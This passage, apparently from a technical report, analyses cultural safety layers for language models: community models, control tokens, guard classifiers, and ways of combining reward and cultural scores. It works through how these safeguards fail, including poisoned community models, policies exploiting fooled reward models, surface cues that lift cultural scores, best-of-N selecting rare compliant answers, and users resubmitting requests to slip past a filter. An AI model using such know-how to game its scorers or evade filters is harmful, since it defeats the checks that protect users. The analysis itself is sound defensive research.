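Another option is to add a separate component and leave the main language model unchanged. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), several small language models, each fine-tuned on text from one community, comment on the user's question before the main model answers. The main model can summarise all the comments or pick the one that best reflects a value or group named in the request.

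It can also respond to each comment separately with probabilities for the possible answers. The system then averages these, using weights such as each community's share of the population:

final probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ.

Averaging limits the damage from one bad community model. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.1, perhaps trained on poisoned local data, writes a comment that leads the main model to give a harmful answer a probability of 0.9. If the main model gives that answer a probability of 0.01 after each of the other models' comments, the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10 per cent.

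But every probability in the formula comes from the main model. If training against a fooled reward model has led it to give the harmful answer a probability of 0.9 regardless of the comment, the average is also 0.9. Summaries have a similar weakness because the main model selects which objections to keep. Picking a single comment is probably the riskiest mode because no other community's comment can offset a bad choice.

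The default communities in *Modular Pluralism* are six groups of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media sources, though the researchers also extended the system to cultures. Their main tests measure how well answers cover or match people's values and opinions, not whether the answers are dangerous.

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds something much smaller, a few learned control tokens for each type of restricted content. These tokens are lists of numbers that the system places in front of the user's request. The language model's weights stay fixed. A developer could switch on one set of tokens for children and another for users in a country that bans gambling. The tests covered topics that may be unsuitable for minors (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex), but not national norms.

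Training rewards refusal when a request falls into an active category. For all other requests, it adds a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model's output with the tokens and without them. With five tokens per category, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8 per cent of the requests it should have refused and 4.3 per cent of those it should have answered. With written instructions, the rates were 76.7 and 10.2 per cent. With four categories active at once, the rate of correct refusals was 100 per cent with the tokens but dropped to 44.5 per cent with written instructions.

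The penalty preserves the model's bad behavior along with its skills. If training with a fooled reward model has led the model to answer a dangerous question outside the active categories, the tokens are trained to leave that answer unchanged. Inside an active category, the tokens should help a great deal, because the model refuses before it writes anything a reward model could overrate.

Best-of-N selection would weaken even that protection. If the model complies with a restricted request 0.2 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of sets of 16 answers would contain one that complies, assuming independent draws. A reward model that scores compliance above refusal would select that answer over the 15 refusals.

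### A filter on the finished answer

A filter checks the answer after the language model has written it and the reward model has selected it. The filter doesn't receive the reward model's score, so a high score can't influence it directly. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard classifier of this kind, developed at Nvidia, that can also check users' prompts.

The researchers started with an English safety dataset and used a language model to identify the quarter of its samples that were tied to a particular culture. Another model rewrote those samples for each target culture, for example by changing a request for a fake American social security card to one for a fake Indian identity card. Four language models then voted on whether each rewritten sample was safe, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. They translated the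 data into eight languages, translated it back, and discarded samples whose safety label had changed. The final dataset has 386,661 samples.

The voting step removes some of the most useful samples for training a cultural filter. A gift that is harmless in America but deeply insulting in China should change from safe to unsafe when the setting changes. Its new label would disagree with the original one, so the sample would be dropped. Harmful samples that most of the voting models wrongly label safe are also dropped, so the filter is trained on few examples of the harms those models miss. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed list of harms and rewriting in English may miss harms specific to one culture.

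Cultural rewriting also made only a small difference. The researchers used an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Averaged over eight tests, an earlier English-only filter scored 64.2. A filter trained on translated data scored 81.7, and cultural rewriting raised that to 82.8. The final version, with added jailbreak examples and stricter quality checks, scored 84.2. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from covering more languages. On answers in an outside test set, the final version scored 72.9, slightly below a rival filter's 74.2.

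A filter can also cover local harms from the start. *Typhoon 2* (2024) introduced a family of Thai language models, along with a classifier for both universally harmful content and topics that are sensitive in Thailand. The classifier did particularly well on the Thai topics. The standard safety benchmarks in its Thai evaluation were machine-translated from English, so they are a weaker test of whether it catches local harm.

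### Adding scores or setting a minimum

Some developers will have two scorers, one for general quality and safety and one for cultural fit, and will need a rule for combining their scores. The table shows invented scores for a good answer, a harmful answer, and the same harmful answer with a surface cue added, such as a mention of the user's country.

| Answer | General score | Cultural score | Sum | Lower of the two |
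|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful | 9 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| Harmful, with surface cue | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the scores selects the harmful answer, by 6 to 3. The cultural scorer correctly rates it 4 points lower than the other answer, but the reward model wrongly rates it 7 points higher. To reverse the result, the cultural score would need more than 1.75 times the weight of the general score, or more than 14 times with the surface cue.

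The system rejects the harmful answer if its cultural score is below the minimum of 0, however highly the reward model scores it. But the surface cue raises the cultural score to 0.5, so the answer passes. If the system then picks the passing answer with the highest general score, the harmful answer wins by 9 to 2.

Taking the lower of the two scores, as Coste and colleagues did with ensembles, does better here. The good answer wins in both cases, and the harmful one wins only if the cue lifts its cultural score above 1. But this rule needs both scorers to use comparable scales, and reward models have no natural scale. Requiring a minimum score has a similar problem, because a developer has to test the scorer on answers from the community to decide what 0 means. A minimum that is too high would reject acceptable answers, and the system needs a fallback answer for when every candidate fails.

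Adding the two scores helps more in policy training than this example of selection suggests. Suppose the starting model gives the harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, its other answers score the same as the good one, and the KL penalty has a weight (β) of 1. Training on the general score alone would raise the harmful share to 92 per cent. Training on the sum would raise it to 17 per cent, because the cultural score cancels much of the reward model's error. That is still far too high, and with the surface cue the share would be 87 per cent.

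### What a second check is worth

A filter is less useful the more often it misses the same harmful answers as the scorer before it. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for a reward model and a cultural filter. The nearest figures come from Lee and colleagues, who compared two general safety judges on 267 harmful answers. Jev confidently missed 11.2 per cent of them and Llama-Guard-3 10.9 per cent.

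Both judges missed the same 15 harmful answers, or 5.6 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only about 1.2 per cent (0.112 × 0.109). Out of 1,000 harmful answers, Jev alone would let through about 112. Adding the second judge would reduce that to about 56, compared with 12 if the errors were independent. The second check is still worth having because it halves the number of misses.

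Once an attacker has fooled the first scorer, the relevant rate is how often the second check misses answers that the first wrongly passed, rather than the joint rate. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 answers that Jev wrongly passed, or half. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The share might also be different for answers found by deliberate search than for ordinary mistakes.

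A cultural filter might overlap less with a reward model than these two judges do with each other, because it has different training data and screens for different problems. But the data may be less different than it seems, since CultureGuard's training samples had to pass a panel of general-purpose models and safety classifiers. Its filter is also built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same model family as the main target of the gibberish attack TOMPA, and models with a common base tend to make similar errors.

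The risk also depends on whether the filter runs before or after the reward model picks an answer. Suppose ten of 16 candidates are harmful, the reward model scores all ten above the good ones, and the filter misses 11.2 per cent of harmful answers. If the reward model picks first and the system refuses whenever the filter rejects its pick, a harmful answer gets through about 11 per cent of the time. If the filter checks all the candidates first and the reward model picks from those that remain, the risk rises to about 70 per cent (1 − 0.888^10). The ten harmful candidates would probably resemble one another, so the real figure should be lower. The same problem arises if the system tries the next-best candidate after each rejection. Refusing after one rejection is safer but leads to more unnecessary refusals.

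### Harm that depends on the culture

Two judges can also miss the same harm because the people who labelled their training data didn't consider it harmful. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined how safety ratings vary around the world. From 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries into cultural zones using World Values Survey results and found that, in six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity.

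They estimate that roughly 10 per cent of the items would probably pass as safe if annotation ignored culture, although people from some cultural backgrounds consider them unsafe. Another judge trained on the same raters' labels would not catch these items. A layer based on local ratings could catch some of them, which is perhaps the best safety argument for having one.

However, culture explains only a small part of the disagreement. Accounting for cultural zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5 per cent on average, so a layer that enforces one national standard will still be wrong for many people in that country. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models were unreliable substitutes for raters from different cultures, although fine-tuned ones could identify items on which cultures disagree. This is a concern for systems that rely on language models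 to label or screen cultural data, such as those of Aakanksha and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues.

The other evidence on culturally specific harm comes from tests of whole language models rather than reward models. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai. About half were translated from a general English safety test, and the rest involved Thai culture or circumstances, such as local slang, false news stories and breaches of etiquette. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and the attack success rate was the share they labelled harmful. The Thai-specific prompts consistently succeeded more often than the general ones.

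Part of this gap may come from the choice of prompts. Models may have seen the English test or something similar during safety training. Some of the Thai prompts also involve milder harms, such as bad manners, which a model may reasonably treat less strictly than crime. Still, the result suggests that general safety training doesn't fully cover local harms. Further training on Thai or other Southeast Asian data had no consistent effect on safety, so adapting a model to a region doesn't automatically make it safer there.

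Ukarapol and colleagues also trained a small classifier to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts. It agreed with them 84.4 per cent of the time, but 79.5 per cent of the examples were safe, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have agreed almost as often. The classifier reads at most 256 tokens of the prompt and answer combined. That may be enough to compare models on a benchmark, but a filter with this limit would miss any harmful content after that point, including in many answers that open with a refusal and then comply.

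Knowing a culture well doesn't seem to make a model respectful towards it. In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries. They tested models on five multiple-choice questions and five offensive requests about each custom. The correlation between knowledge and respect was mostly close to zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.23 for Canada and −0.21 for China, even though the model answered about 90 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly for both countries.

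The high accuracy is one reason for caution, because when a model gets nearly every question right, there is little variation in its knowledge to correlate with anything. But the accuracy also shows that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. On Chinese customs, the same model's average respect score was only 60 out of 100. When Kang and colleagues had models use what they knew about the relevant custom while answering, the respect score rose from about 56 to 68.

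A reward model can correctly favor answers that say guests in Japan take off their shoes and still give a high score to an answer that mocks the custom. Tests of cultural facts don't measure that weakness, so a developer choosing a cultural scorer would also need to test it on offensive and harmful answers.

A layer made of written instructions may also work differently in different languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations in which groups of language-model agents talked to one another, and varied how many agents were instructed to behave in an aligned way. Fukui measured "collective pathology", an index of unhealthy group behaviour. With more aligned agents, the index fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". Across 16 languages, the instructions had the intended effect in eight and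 no effect or the opposite effect in the other eight.

The Japanese result is less certain than the English one. Its p-value was 0.038, and when Fukui repeated the experiment with three model families, the English benefit appeared in all of them but the Japanese backfire depended on the model. The index also measures how groups of agents behave, not whether one assistant gives a user dangerous advice. The study is a good reason to test an instruction-based layer in every language it will serve, but it isn't evidence that cultural layers generally cause harm.

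### Keeping the filter out of training

The main argument for a separate filter is that a policy can't learn to exploit a check that has no influence on its training. A filter that the developer adds after training has its own mistakes, but training hasn't pushed the policy towards them. Bukharin and colleagues also found that answers designed to fool one reward model rarely fooled others, which suggests that many exploits are specific to the reward model they target.

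Lee and colleagues come closest to testing this idea, though with general safety judges. Two judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss, monitored their training runs without affecting the reward. With WildGuard as the reward, the harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose significantly in one of two runs, but the researchers report that rise only with gpt-oss as the judge. They warn that a monitoring judge similar to the one in the reward can miss the same harm. So would a separate filter with the same weakness as the reward model, even if it had no part in training. No person checked the WildGuard results, and some of gpt-oss's verdicts may be wrong.

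A filter can also lose its independence gradually. If a developer trains the next policy only on answers that passed the filter, the filter becomes part of the reward. Choosing between training checkpoints by how often the filter objects has a similar but weaker effect. A developer can avoid this by using one cultural judge during development and reserving another for the deployed system, with the second judge coming from a different model family and using labels from local people.

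Users can also search for the filter's mistakes. If a filter misses 11.2 per cent of harmful requests, someone who submits one five times would get past it at least once about 45 per cent of the time, assuming each attempt were independent and the language model always complied. Limiting repeated attempts and hiding the filter's scores would slow this search, regardless of what the reward model has learned.
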